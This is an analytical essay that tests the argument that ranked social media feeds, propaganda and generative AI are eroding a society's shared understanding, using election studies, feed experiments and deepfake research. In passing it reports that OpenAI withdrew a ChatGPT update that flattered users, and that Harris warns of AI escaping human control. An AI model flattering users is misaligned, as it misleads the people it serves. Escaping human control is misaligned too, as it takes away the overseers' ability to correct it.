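# The breakdown of collective sensemaking: the argument of Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Center for Humane Technology

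## Who makes the argument and how it runs

Since the late 2010s a loose group of American writers and technologists has argued that modern societies are losing the ability to work out together what is happening to them and what to do about it. They blame companies that tune feeds to hold attention, and states and parties that run campaigns exploiting those feeds. Since 2023 they have also put much of the blame on generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher, has stated the argument most fully, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, have brought it to its largest audience.

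### People and sources

Schmachtenberger works mostly in long recorded conversations. The best known is *The War on Sensemaking*, a film that the YouTube channel Rebel Wisdom published on 19 August 2019. Thirteen months later he covered the same ground, with more about social media, in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking* (2020). The host, Jim Rutt, is a businessman who joined one of the first consumer online services in 1980. Rutt and the technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall were in the original "Game B" discussion group. The group uses "Game A" for the competitive order that has run the West since about 1700 and "Game B" for whatever might replace it. Hall introduced Rutt to Schmachtenberger, as the two men recall in a later episode of the show.

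That later episode concerned the Consilience Project, a series of essays on public understanding that began to appear in 2021. Rutt advises the project, and Schmachtenberger directs its strategy. According to its *About the Project* page, the essays carry no individual by-lines, and the parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, is responsible for their content, although the P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Epistemic Commons* lists the essay of 27 February 2021 under Schmachtenberger's name. The project also refuses advertising and paywalls, a policy that follows from its diagnosis of how money affects information.

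According to the Center for Humane Technology's *about us* page, Harris was a design ethicist at Google in the early 2010s when he wrote a presentation asking for more respect for users' attention. The presentation went viral, and in 2018 he founded the Center with Raskin and Randima Fernando. In *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm*, his testimony to a congressional hearing in January 2020, Harris (2020) said that technology companies had become the "eyes, ears, and mouth" through which people make sense of the world. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* brought his argument to a mass audience later that year. The Center widened its focus when generative AI arrived, according to its *The Issues* page, and in March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave the talk "The AI Dilemma".

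All three founders appear in Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc*, which opened in cinemas in March 2026. It had reached Netflix by September, when the Center announced this in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). By then shared understanding had become a smaller part of the Center's message. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page lists seven principles on matters such as safety testing, liability and jobs. None has public knowledge as its main subject, though one includes a warning that AI could be used to manipulate and destabilise populations.

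The two camps have drawn on each other's ideas, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In the 2019 film, Schmachtenberger credits Harris with the comparison between a feed's software and a chess program that no human can beat. Harris opens his statement to Congress by thanking Forrest Landry, a philosopher and repeat guest of Rutt's. The Center for Humane Technology's notes to its podcast episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) describe Schmachtenberger as "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris".

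### Three terms

*Sensemaking* means working out what is going on well enough to choose what to do. It is collective when many people must do it together. The organisational theorist Karl Weick brought the word into the study of organisations in the 1970s, and he used it to analyse disasters such as the Mann Gulch forest fire, in which thirteen firefighters died. The blogger drossbucket looked for a link between Weick's use of the word and Schmachtenberger's and found no clear one. Weick's theory puts plausibility ahead of accuracy, because people in the middle of events need a story they can act on, whereas Schmachtenberger wants people's beliefs to match reality.

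The *epistemic commons* is the set of norms, institutions and trusted sources through which a public accepts some facts as settled. The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021) says free speech, a free press, public education and the postal system were among the things that supported it in early America.

Schmachtenberger uses *information ecology* to mean all the sources from which people learn about the world, from advertisers and governments to neighbours, seen as one system that can be polluted. He thinks a person who misleads others for gain acts much like a factory that dumps waste in a river, keeping the profit and leaving the harm to everyone downstream. His smallest example is an author who praises a friend's bad book on its cover.

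### Beyond false news and filter bubbles

The argument would hold even in a country where nobody published a false sentence, though listeners often take it for a complaint about fake news. The Consilience Project's *How to Mislead with Facts* describes ways to mislead with true statements, such as reporting a finding without its error margins, mentioning only the studies on one side, or attaching a word like "frightening" before the reader has had time to think. The essay adds that fact-checking can even help a misleading campaign, since a verified fact persuades better than a doubtful one. Counting false stories therefore tests only a small part of the argument.

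Schmachtenberger's argument relies partly on a strong version of the filter bubble, the idea that feeds show people only what they already agree with. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a Trump supporter and a Biden supporter could each scroll Facebook for ten hours and not see a single news item in common. But he doesn't think the problem began with feeds. He grants that there was also manipulation when America had three television networks, though viewers at least saw the same thing and could argue about it. He also thinks a reader who escaped every bubble would still face sources with reasons to mislead, on subjects too complex to check alone. If filter bubbles turn out to be rare, that would weaken one premise of his argument but not others.

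### Why Schmachtenberger expects distortion everywhere

Schmachtenberger starts with the example of someone watching a rabbit in the woods. The watcher learns about the rabbit from the light that bounces off it, without the rabbit intending to communicate anything. A person who speaks, however, chooses the signal and can choose it for its effect on the listener. Whenever their interests differ, the speaker has a reason to say something other than the plain truth.

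He then finds such gaps at every scale. A seller wants the customer to think the product is the best one, whether or not it is. A company with a breakthrough in cancer research keeps it from rival laboratories until it can make money from the patent. This involves no lie, but it leaves everyone else knowing less. Two intelligence agencies of one government hide things from each other because they compete for the same budget, and two officers in one agency may do the same when they compete for a promotion.

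Schmachtenberger argues that technology has ended a balance between deceivers and their targets among people. Such a balance exists in nature. Some caterpillars have a false head on the tail, which leads birds to peck at the wrong end, but birds get better at spotting the trick about as fast as caterpillars get better at playing it. In his account, a company with teams of ad-testers and machine learning faces an individual who may not know that any contest is under way.

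He adds a second mechanism that works even when nobody lies. Ideas that urge their holders to spread them will outnumber ideas that don't, whether or not they are true. He suggests that this is how a teaching of forgiveness could end in the Crusades. He calls such ideas memes, units of culture that copy themselves as genes do. Conversational Leadership's *What can we trust?*, a sympathetic commentary on the film, calls meme theory pseudoscience and uses "belief" in place of "meme", which takes little away from the argument.

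The first mechanism can be stated more exactly using a well-known counterpart in economics, a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. A speaker knows some quantity, such as the quality of a product, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to act on the true value, while the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the listener's action and the one that side wants. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. When *b* is zero, the speaker can report the exact value and the listener can believe it. When *b* is 0.1, the speaker can credibly convey at most whether quality is above or below 0.3, and when *b* is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

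Schmachtenberger is right that less information gets through as the conflict of interest widens, but the damage in the model is of a different kind. The listener knows the size of *b*, discounts what the speaker says, and ends up ill-informed but not fooled. Schmachtenberger's more pessimistic account requires listeners who misjudge the speaker's motives or don't notice them. That surely happens, though how often will differ between a car dealer, whom everyone suspects, and a feed that passes for neutral.

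### True, truthful and representative

Schmachtenberger names three qualities a message needs to serve its listener well. It is *truthful* if the speaker believes it, *true* if it matches a reality that other people can check, and *representative* if it leaves the listener with a fair picture of the whole. A sincere recommendation of a quack cure is truthful but not true. A failure to be representative is the hardest to see, and he illustrates it with drug research.

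A company can patent a new synthetic molecule, but usually not a natural one. Phase three trials, the large tests that come before approval, are expensive, so companies fund them when a patent will let them recover the money. Suppose there are a hundred synthetic compounds and a hundred from plants, and ten in each group work. Companies test all the synthetic compounds but only ten of the plant ones. Journals will then report ten effective synthetic drugs and, on average, one effective plant remedy. Every trial is run honestly and its result is correct, but a reader who counts successes will conclude that synthetic compounds are ten times as promising. To see that the success rate was one in ten for both groups, the reader also needs to know how many compounds the companies tested in each.

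The example is not a reason to replace a tested drug with an untested herb, because the trials still show what the drug does. They provide no evidence about the ninety plants that nobody tested. It is also fair to apply Schmachtenberger's own test to him. When he gave this example, he was director of research and development at Neurohacker Collective, which sells dietary supplements.

Evidence from medicine supports his general point that interests distort the record, and it also shows that rules can correct some of the distortion. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The regulator had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the journals looked positive, because most of the failures had gone unpublished or been presented as successes. Turner's team repeated the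 comparison for newer drugs in 2022, after the law had begun to require public registration of trials. The share of failed trials that companies reported plainly had risen from about a tenth to about half.

### Is half of science wrong, and most news propaganda?

Schmachtenberger goes much further. In the Rebel Wisdom film he says that "the things called news are mostly propaganda", and that within five years "something like 50%" of the articles in famous medical journals turn out to be mostly inaccurate. He names the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as an example and cites no study.

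The nearest match is a study that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published in the same journal in 2005. (Conversational Leadership defends the film's attitude to scientific papers with a magazine article about medical research that also features Ioannidis.) He took 45 very highly cited clinical papers, each of which reported that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven. Twenty held up, and nobody had properly retested the other eleven. Of the 34 that were retested, 14 (41%) proved wrong or exaggerated, and only seven (about a fifth) proved wrong outright. Five of the six non-randomised studies proved wrong or exaggerated, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials.

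Replication rates are lower in some other fields. In 2015 a large collaboration of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and got a statistically significant result in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. In 2018 a team repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and replicated 13. Half is a reasonable guess for the share of findings that hold up in some kinds of research, but it is too low for large randomised trials. Schmachtenberger is wrong to say that 50% amounts to a coin toss. If one candidate treatment in ten works, and half of those a journal reports as successful do, then a treatment reported as successful is five times as likely to work as one picked at random.

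The claim about news is harder to test because he defines propaganda by its motive, as "narrative warfare for some agency". Every news outlet has an owner with interests, so the claim is close to true by definition, however many reports actually mislead. If he means that most reports mislead, he gives no count to support it.

He also gives too little weight to how conflicting interests expose error. The replication failures were discovered because researchers could build their reputations by finding them, and newspapers have good reason to expose their rivals' mistakes. His premise holds only as a tendency, which is strongest where listeners cannot check a claim, do not know the speaker's motive and do not hear from the speaker's competitors.

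### The argument in order

None of these people has published the argument as a list of steps, but the conversations, testimony and essays together contain six premises. The first three would apply to any large modern society, even one without the internet. The fifth depends partly on the fourth, and the sixth depends partly on both. If social media feeds proved harmless, propagandists would have less division to exploit and AI would have less to speed up. The conclusion would then rest on conditions that democracies have long lived with.

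1. Good collective decisions need shared sensemaking. People who cannot agree on what is happening will block one another's solutions.
2. Conflicting interests distort information, by lies, by silence and by the selection of true facts.
3. Public problems outgrow people's capacity to learn. In *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, the Consilience Project gives climate change, nuclear waste and pandemics as cases that no citizen can check in person and that experts themselves cannot fully predict.
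4. Engagement ranking, which orders a feed by what software predicts will keep each user clicking, sharing or watching, divides people and inflames them.
5. Information warfare exploits the division. States, parties and other groups use true or false messages to weaken or steer a population, and they need only push each camp further the way it is already going.
6. Generative AI strengthens the effects in premises 4 and 5. Harris had an early form of this in 2020, when he told Congress that deepfakes, fabricated recordings of real people, were "checkmate" for human judgment.

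Therefore society loses the ability to coordinate against catastrophe, at a time when its technology makes catastrophe easier to cause.

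## What ranked feeds and information warfare do to shared understanding

### From advertising to division

Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, and they can sell more of it when people stay longer. Schmachtenberger built premise 4 on this fact in his 2020 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show. A platform holds far more posts than anyone can read, and engagement ranking determines which of them each person sees. The ranking software can draw on clicks, shares and even how long a mouse pointer rests on a post. Schmachtenberger says that after 300 likes, Facebook can predict his preferences better than his spouse can. The number probably comes from a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, whose software was better than spouses at guessing people's scores on a personality questionnaire, a narrower skill than predicting what they will like.

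Few people plan to spend six hours on Facebook, so the posts that keep them there longest are those that make them forget their plans. Schmachtenberger argues that frightening and infuriating posts do this because humans evolved to attend to threats. Posts that confirm what a reader already believes do it too. Since the software tailors each feed to one person, the public splits into many camps, and people grow angrier and more certain while understanding less. Some give up on working things out and choose a leader or a group to trust instead. Schmachtenberger calls the feeling behind this *epistemic nihilism*, the sense that nothing can really be known, so claims of truth look like attempts to gain power. In his view, all of this is a side effect of selling users' time, and it can happen without anyone at Facebook wanting it.

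Harris had given Rutt his version some months earlier, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 38*. He imagines all of YouTube's videos in a line, from calm lectures at one end to wild conspiracy theories at the other. He says that wherever a viewer starts, the next video most likely to keep them watching is closer to the conspiracy theories. He also thinks publishers face a *multipolar trap*, in which each party must join a harmful race because it would lose by holding back alone. For example, a science magazine that refuses to exaggerate its headlines loses readers to one that exaggerates. If he is right, feeds also change what people read elsewhere.

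Rutt dates the change to about 2004. Before then, he says, good information online usually cost money, and a service did best by giving customers what they wanted quickly, because their time online was expensive to provide. Then computing and bandwidth became cheap enough for advertising to pay for everything. This history is too simple. The Source, the service Rutt joined in 1980, billed by the hour, so it also made more money when customers stayed longer. And Twitter carried advertising for years before it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Advertising gave services a motive to keep people online, but ranking by engagement also required software that came later.

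Researchers have confirmed much of the first half of the chain. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first hundred posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, would see with ranking on and with ranking off. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite several studies in which sensational, moralising or hostile posts drew more engagement than others. Harris's picture of YouTube has less support. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of its recommendations have found little evidence of filter bubbles.

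### What two voters see in common

Data that Meta, Facebook's owner, shared with academics help gauge how surprising it would be if Schmachtenberger's Trump and Biden supporters had no news item in common after ten hours. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some 640,000 political news links circulated widely on Facebook in the five months around the 2020 election. Posts with such links made up 3.9% of what American adults saw there.

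A reader who spends ten seconds on each post sees 3,600 posts in ten hours, of which about 140 are political news. If two people each drew 140 stories at random from the 640,000, the chance that they shared at least one would be about 3%. Real feeds favour popular and recent stories, which raises the chance considerably. Still, two Biden supporters could also finish with no stories in common, simply because so many are available.

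It matters more how one-sided each feed is. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured this for American adults on Facebook in the summer of 2020. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, 14.7% came from the other side, and the rest came from sources in between. For news alone, the like-minded share was 47%. About one user in five, or roughly 48 million of the 231 million Americans on Facebook each month, got more than three-quarters of everything they saw from like-minded sources. The figures are based on who posted, and a post from a like-minded source may well have nothing to do with politics.

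Another of the Meta studies, which Iyer summarises, shows Facebook's part in the sorting. Its measure of segregation runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites in the same proportions, to 1, when they share none. The sites people saw scored about 0.35. The score was higher for the news that reached users' feeds than for the news they could have seen, and higher still for the news they clicked on or shared. Ranking and users' own choices therefore both increase segregation, but the two groups are still far from having no shared reality.

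### Experiments that change the feed

To test whether one-sided feeds shape people's opinions or merely reflect them, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for half of the participants. This group saw more posts from the other side and slightly less incivility, but ended up no different from the control group on eight measures, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They were also more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they did see, so some of the demand for such posts evidently comes from users themselves.

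In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users an unranked feed, with the newest posts first, for the same three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Schmachtenberger would expect, and the share of uncivil posts they saw on Facebook fell by almost half. Yet neither their polarisation nor their political knowledge changed significantly. As Iyer points out, the test did not fully remove the influence of ranking. Participants' friends still used ranked feeds and passed on what they found there, and participants moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

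Untrustworthy sources had a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked Facebook feed than of the chronological one, which seemed to count in ranking's favour. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data, they estimated that these changes cut the share of untrustworthy news views by about 24%.

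If we treat the emergency changes as covering the whole experiment, a rough correction suggests that the normal ranked feed would have carried about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true figure is uncertain, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes covered only part of the period. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. The dispute is mostly about what people saw, and it gives no direct reason to think their attitudes would have changed in a normal year, although Bagchi and colleagues warn that other results might change too.

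Experiments on X have found that changing the feed can affect polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one without the company's help, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser software used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, then moved those posts up or down in the feed. The 1,256 participants used the altered feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Hostility between American parties rises by roughly that much in three years, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

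Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They tried five alternative rankings, some of which promoted thoughtful posts or added reliable news. On average, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. Participants warmed to their opponents and cooled towards their own side. But their news knowledge and their empathy for the other party did not improve, and they reported slightly worse experiences online. The software worked only on desktop computers, so the participants' phones kept the ordinary feed.

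This experiment is also evidence against the idea that companies must choose between profit and a calmer public. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but use of X rose by 0.32 minutes, so on X, at least, the existing ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there.

Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on people who were used to the ranked one.

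The likely reason is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following. If so, an experiment that only turns ranking off, as the 2020 one did, will miss much of ranking's influence. However, only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

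Seven weeks of ranking pushed opinion in one direction but left hostility between the parties unchanged. Ranking also cut the share of posts from news organisations from about 27% to 11%, and activists and entertainers filled much of the space. These findings support a different worry from Schmachtenberger's. People who get less of their information from reporters have fewer shared facts to argue over, even if they dislike one another no more than before.

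The studies' results differ partly because the studies changed different things. Politics made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so showing less from like-minded sources mostly affected posts about family and hobbies. About half the posts in the X sample were political, and Piccardi's team targeted the hostile ones. Sample size doesn't explain the difference well, because Nyhan's experiment could detect a change in party hostility of about 0.02 standard deviations, less than the 0.027 that Stray's team found. Time may also matter. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, Gauthier's team suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities.

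None of the experimenters measured shared sensemaking itself. Their closest measures were tests of what people knew or whether they believed false claims, and no change of feed made a detectable difference on those tests. So there is fair evidence that feeds can raise hostility a little, but almost none from these experiments that feeds make people "more wrong", as Schmachtenberger put it.

### Could short experiments miss the harm?

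Defenders of the argument can reply that a few weeks on a different feed cannot undo, or even reveal, what ranking has done to a whole society. The participants' friends, newspapers and politicians had spent years adapting to ranked feeds, and they carried on as before. Stray and colleagues accept this point and expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because writers and politicians would then have reason to produce different material. Nyhan and colleagues likewise say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

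The reply is a good one, but it leaves the large claim untested, and the evidence from whole societies counts against it. If damage built up steadily in individuals, long-standing Facebook users might respond differently from newer ones, but Nyhan's team found no sign of that. Hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the trend began well before social media. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve rich countries over a similar period and found that hostility had fallen in six of them, including Germany and Sweden, where people also took up the internet and social media. Feeds may well have increased hostility in America, but they cannot have started the trend, and they do not have the same effect everywhere.

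### How information warfare uses the division

The Consilience Project's essay *It's a MAD Information War* makes the fullest case for premise 5, that propagandists exploit existing divisions. Its title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

The essay's main examples are Russian operations that relied heavily on material that was true or at least defensible. In 2016 Russian agents stole emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. The emails were real, and they divided Democrats as well as helping Republicans attack Clinton. (The essay gets one detail wrong: WikiLeaks published Podesta's emails, while the Russian site DC Leaks carried other stolen material.) Russian staff also ran Blacktivist, a Twitter account that posed as a Black American activist. Many readers thought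 its posts on race were perceptive, and people shared them millions of times. The account helped to organise real protests and urged Black voters to choose a third-party candidate over Clinton. A fact-checker could have approved much of this material without addressing the deception, which was about who was speaking and why.

The Project is much less convincing on how far such operations change what people do. It reports estimates that Americans shared Russian propaganda hundreds of millions of times around the 2016 election, and that bots produced almost a fifth of the Twitter discussion. These estimates measure reach, and a person who shares a post may already have agreed with it. The feed experiments also show how little opinions can change even when researchers alter much of what people see. The Project also says that Germany "had its capitol stormed" in 2020, probably in large part because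 of online propaganda. The crowd reached the steps of the parliament building but did not get in, and the essay does not measure what brought it there.

Leaks are a stronger example than bots. Stolen emails reach the public through newspapers and television as well as feeds, and they can occupy a campaign for weeks whether or not they change many votes. Such an operation would have worked in 1980, so to that extent premise 5 can hold even if premise 4 is weak.

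The Project's most original claim is that propagandists damage their own side's judgment, so that "you can be blinded by your own smokescreen". A government that misleads its public must employ skilled deceivers, who also report to the government. During the Cold War, the essay says, both the CIA and the KGB deceived their own governments about how well their campaigns were going, to keep government support. Leaders cannot easily check such reports with outside experts, who have grown up with the same propaganda, or with foreign governments, which have their own reasons to mislead. The Project believes that this spiral of distrust eventually brought down the Soviet Union. The mechanism is plausible and follows from the conflicts of interest behind premise 2. But it is only one possible explanation of the Soviet collapse, since the country also had a failing economy and restive republics,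 and it had lasted for about seventy years.

### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

According to The Consilience Project, each party and state builds up its propaganda because its rivals are doing so. It argues that this arms race can end only with every side losing the epistemic commons, when people can no longer use language to cooperate. The Project traces large-scale digital campaigning in America to Barack Obama's team in 2012 and says that both parties used bots in 2016 and 2020. It concludes that since nobody can win, all sides must put these weapons aside, as they have so far done with nuclear ones.

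The comparison holds in one important respect, because two parties in one country share a public. A party that wins by teaching voters to distrust every source will have trouble governing when it needs them to believe a warning about a flood or an epidemic.

But the nuclear powers held back because they expected immediate and unmistakable ruin, and information warfare threatens nothing of the kind. Suppose a propaganda campaign gains 3 points for the party that runs it and takes 2 points from each party in lost public trust. A party that campaigns alone finishes at plus 1, and its rival at minus 2. If both campaign, each gains 3 and loses 4, finishing at minus 1. Each party does better by campaigning, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If the damage were 100 points instead of 2, as in a nuclear exchange, attacking first would leave the attacker at minus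 97, so even a selfish government would refrain.

Information warfare is therefore a multipolar trap, and fear alone will not stop it. The harm builds gradually, so a government can never tell that one more fake account will be fatal. The threshold for an attack is also unclear. A missile launch is plainly an attack, but a sponsored protest or a slanted documentary may be ordinary politics.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. The Project calls this war "almost invisible", since the best propaganda doesn't look like propaganda and fellow citizens produce much of it. Some of the people involved have no stake in the outcome. The essay describes people in a town in what is now North Macedonia who made a great deal of money by flooding America with false stories. A threat to ruin public debate in return would not deter them. States are also unevenly exposed, because a government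 that censors its own media can attack an open society while shielding its own public. The Project replies that such governments eventually lose touch with reality, which may be true, but such a distant consequence is a weak deterrent.

The Project's partial answer is that governments have not yet recognised these weapons for what they are, and that agreements on biological and atomic weapons came only after people understood the danger. But a government that fully understood the danger would still gain by cheating while others held back. It would also want proof that its rivals had stopped, and a few hundred people running false accounts from an office building are much easier to hide than a missile site.

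## Whether generative AI speeds up the breakdown

Running false accounts used to take an office full of people who could write convincingly in a foreign language. Generative AI can now do most of that writing. According to premise 6, the technology worsens the division that social media feeds cause and strengthens the campaigns that exploit it. Harris and Raskin make this case most fully in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

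### Curation AI and creation AI

In the talk, Harris and Raskin describe social media as humanity's first contact with AI. They call it *curation AI* because the software only chose which existing posts people saw. The second contact is with *creation AI*, which produces text, images and voices. They say humanity lost the first encounter to a fairly simple technology, and they expect humanity to lose the second too.

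Harris and Raskin expect generative AI to speed up the breakdown partly because companies are racing one another. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, so no company feels it can release its products slowly and carefully. They predict that chatbots will compete for intimacy as feeds competed for attention, and that the winner will be the company whose chatbot becomes a person's closest confidant. They also expect AI to become entangled with society before there are rules for it. Newspapers, election campaigns and teenagers' friendships all depended on feeds by the time lawmakers understood the technology.

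There is some evidence for both expectations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and admitted that it had relied too much on their short-term feedback. Early in 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives it more reason to hold people's attention, as feeds do. Rules have lagged too. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes the many ads that did not disclose their use of AI to a patchwork of state laws. But the comparison with feeds is loose, because most people open a chatbot with a question, and a company whose chatbot gives bad practical advice will lose customers.

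In Schmachtenberger's broader account, damage to public understanding is only one of many harms that AI accelerates. organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* quotes him as saying in 2023 that a technology which confers a competitive advantage "becomes obligate", because anyone who refuses it loses to rivals who don't, which is another case of the multipolar trap. In an extract from the same conversation, P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, he contrasts intelligence, which achieves goals, with wisdom, which should choose them. He thinks part of human intelligence already escapes the control of wisdom, and that AI makes this part grow exponentially. His account is hard to test because he doesn't say what should happen by when.

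Harris now puts more weight on the AI race than on public understanding. In March 2026 he warned on the podcast The Great Simplification of job losses, concentrated wealth, mass surveillance and AI that escapes human control. He mentioned shared understanding mainly as something social media feeds had already damaged. The next month, on the podcast Making Sense (2026), he called social media a "baby AI" that had been enough to break down shared reality. He said of his warnings about social media that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", and argued that outcomes can be predicted from incentives.

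The feed experiments do not support such a strong claim. Incentives are a good guide to what companies and campaigns will try, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether the public will respond. The 2023 talk is more useful here because three of its forecasts are specific enough to check.

### Voices and faces

Raskin said that 2023 was "the year that all content-based verification breaks". He meant that people would no longer be able to confirm someone's identity by their appearance or voice. He had just played a voice that software had cloned from three seconds of audio, and he warned that criminals would use a child's cloned voice to get information from parents.

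He was largely right about human senses. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on deepfake detection in 2024 and found that people were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised clones only about 60% of the time. Pal (2026) reports in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* that training helps with faces, but the fakes keep improving.

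Criminals already use generative AI for fraud. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which all his colleagues were deepfakes. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 62% of organisations said they had faced a deepfake attack in the past year (cited in Ganglani, 2026, *AI Voice Detector*). That figure counts attempts, which may not have caused any losses.

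The US Federal Trade Commission recorded about $2.7 billion in losses to impostors in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024, a rise of roughly a tenth. Losses should have risen much more if verification had broken everywhere in 2023, so the figures suggest that it mostly kept working. But many victims never report a fraud, and the figures don't separate AI from older methods, so fraud using cloned voices could still have increased a lot.

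One reason is that institutions seldom have to rely on a face or voice alone. Suppose one call in a thousand uses a cloned voice, and a listener judges both real and cloned voices correctly 60% of the time. Out of a million calls, the listener will rightly suspect 600 clones and wrongly suspect 399,600 real callers. Listening more carefully won't solve this, but hanging up and calling back on a known number will defeat most of the clones. Raskin correctly forecast that faces and voices would become unreliable evidence, but he overestimated how much depended on them.

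People following a public debate can't check a suspected fake by phoning the person it shows. Farid, a leading expert on digital forgeries, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Much of this may be entertainment that misleads nobody about anything important, but the amount of fake content also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but generally not when there was video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare, so denying a real video may work better now.

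### "The last human election"

Raskin also said that "2024 will be the last human election". He explained that people would still stand for office, but as figureheads, and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He predicted that AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population, and run bots that befriended voters over six years to persuade them.

The 2024 elections showed little sign of this. In the best-known American case, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, which Biden won easily. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the year's evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that fears about AI had been overblown. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that most of the deceptive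 ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

But the forecast was about later elections, so the American midterms of November 2026 are a better test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that by 11 October researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos containing AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. In one video, a fabricated James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue about God and gender.

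Talarico won, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), and Republicans lost heavily across the country. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, the polls should have overestimated Democrats instead.

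The ads may still have had an effect, since a president's party usually loses seats in midterms and Republicans might have done worse without them. Money spent on ads also doesn't measure computing power, because some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. Even so, the side that used AI far more lost, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that computing power now decides elections. The claim about six-year friendships with bots can't be judged before 2029.

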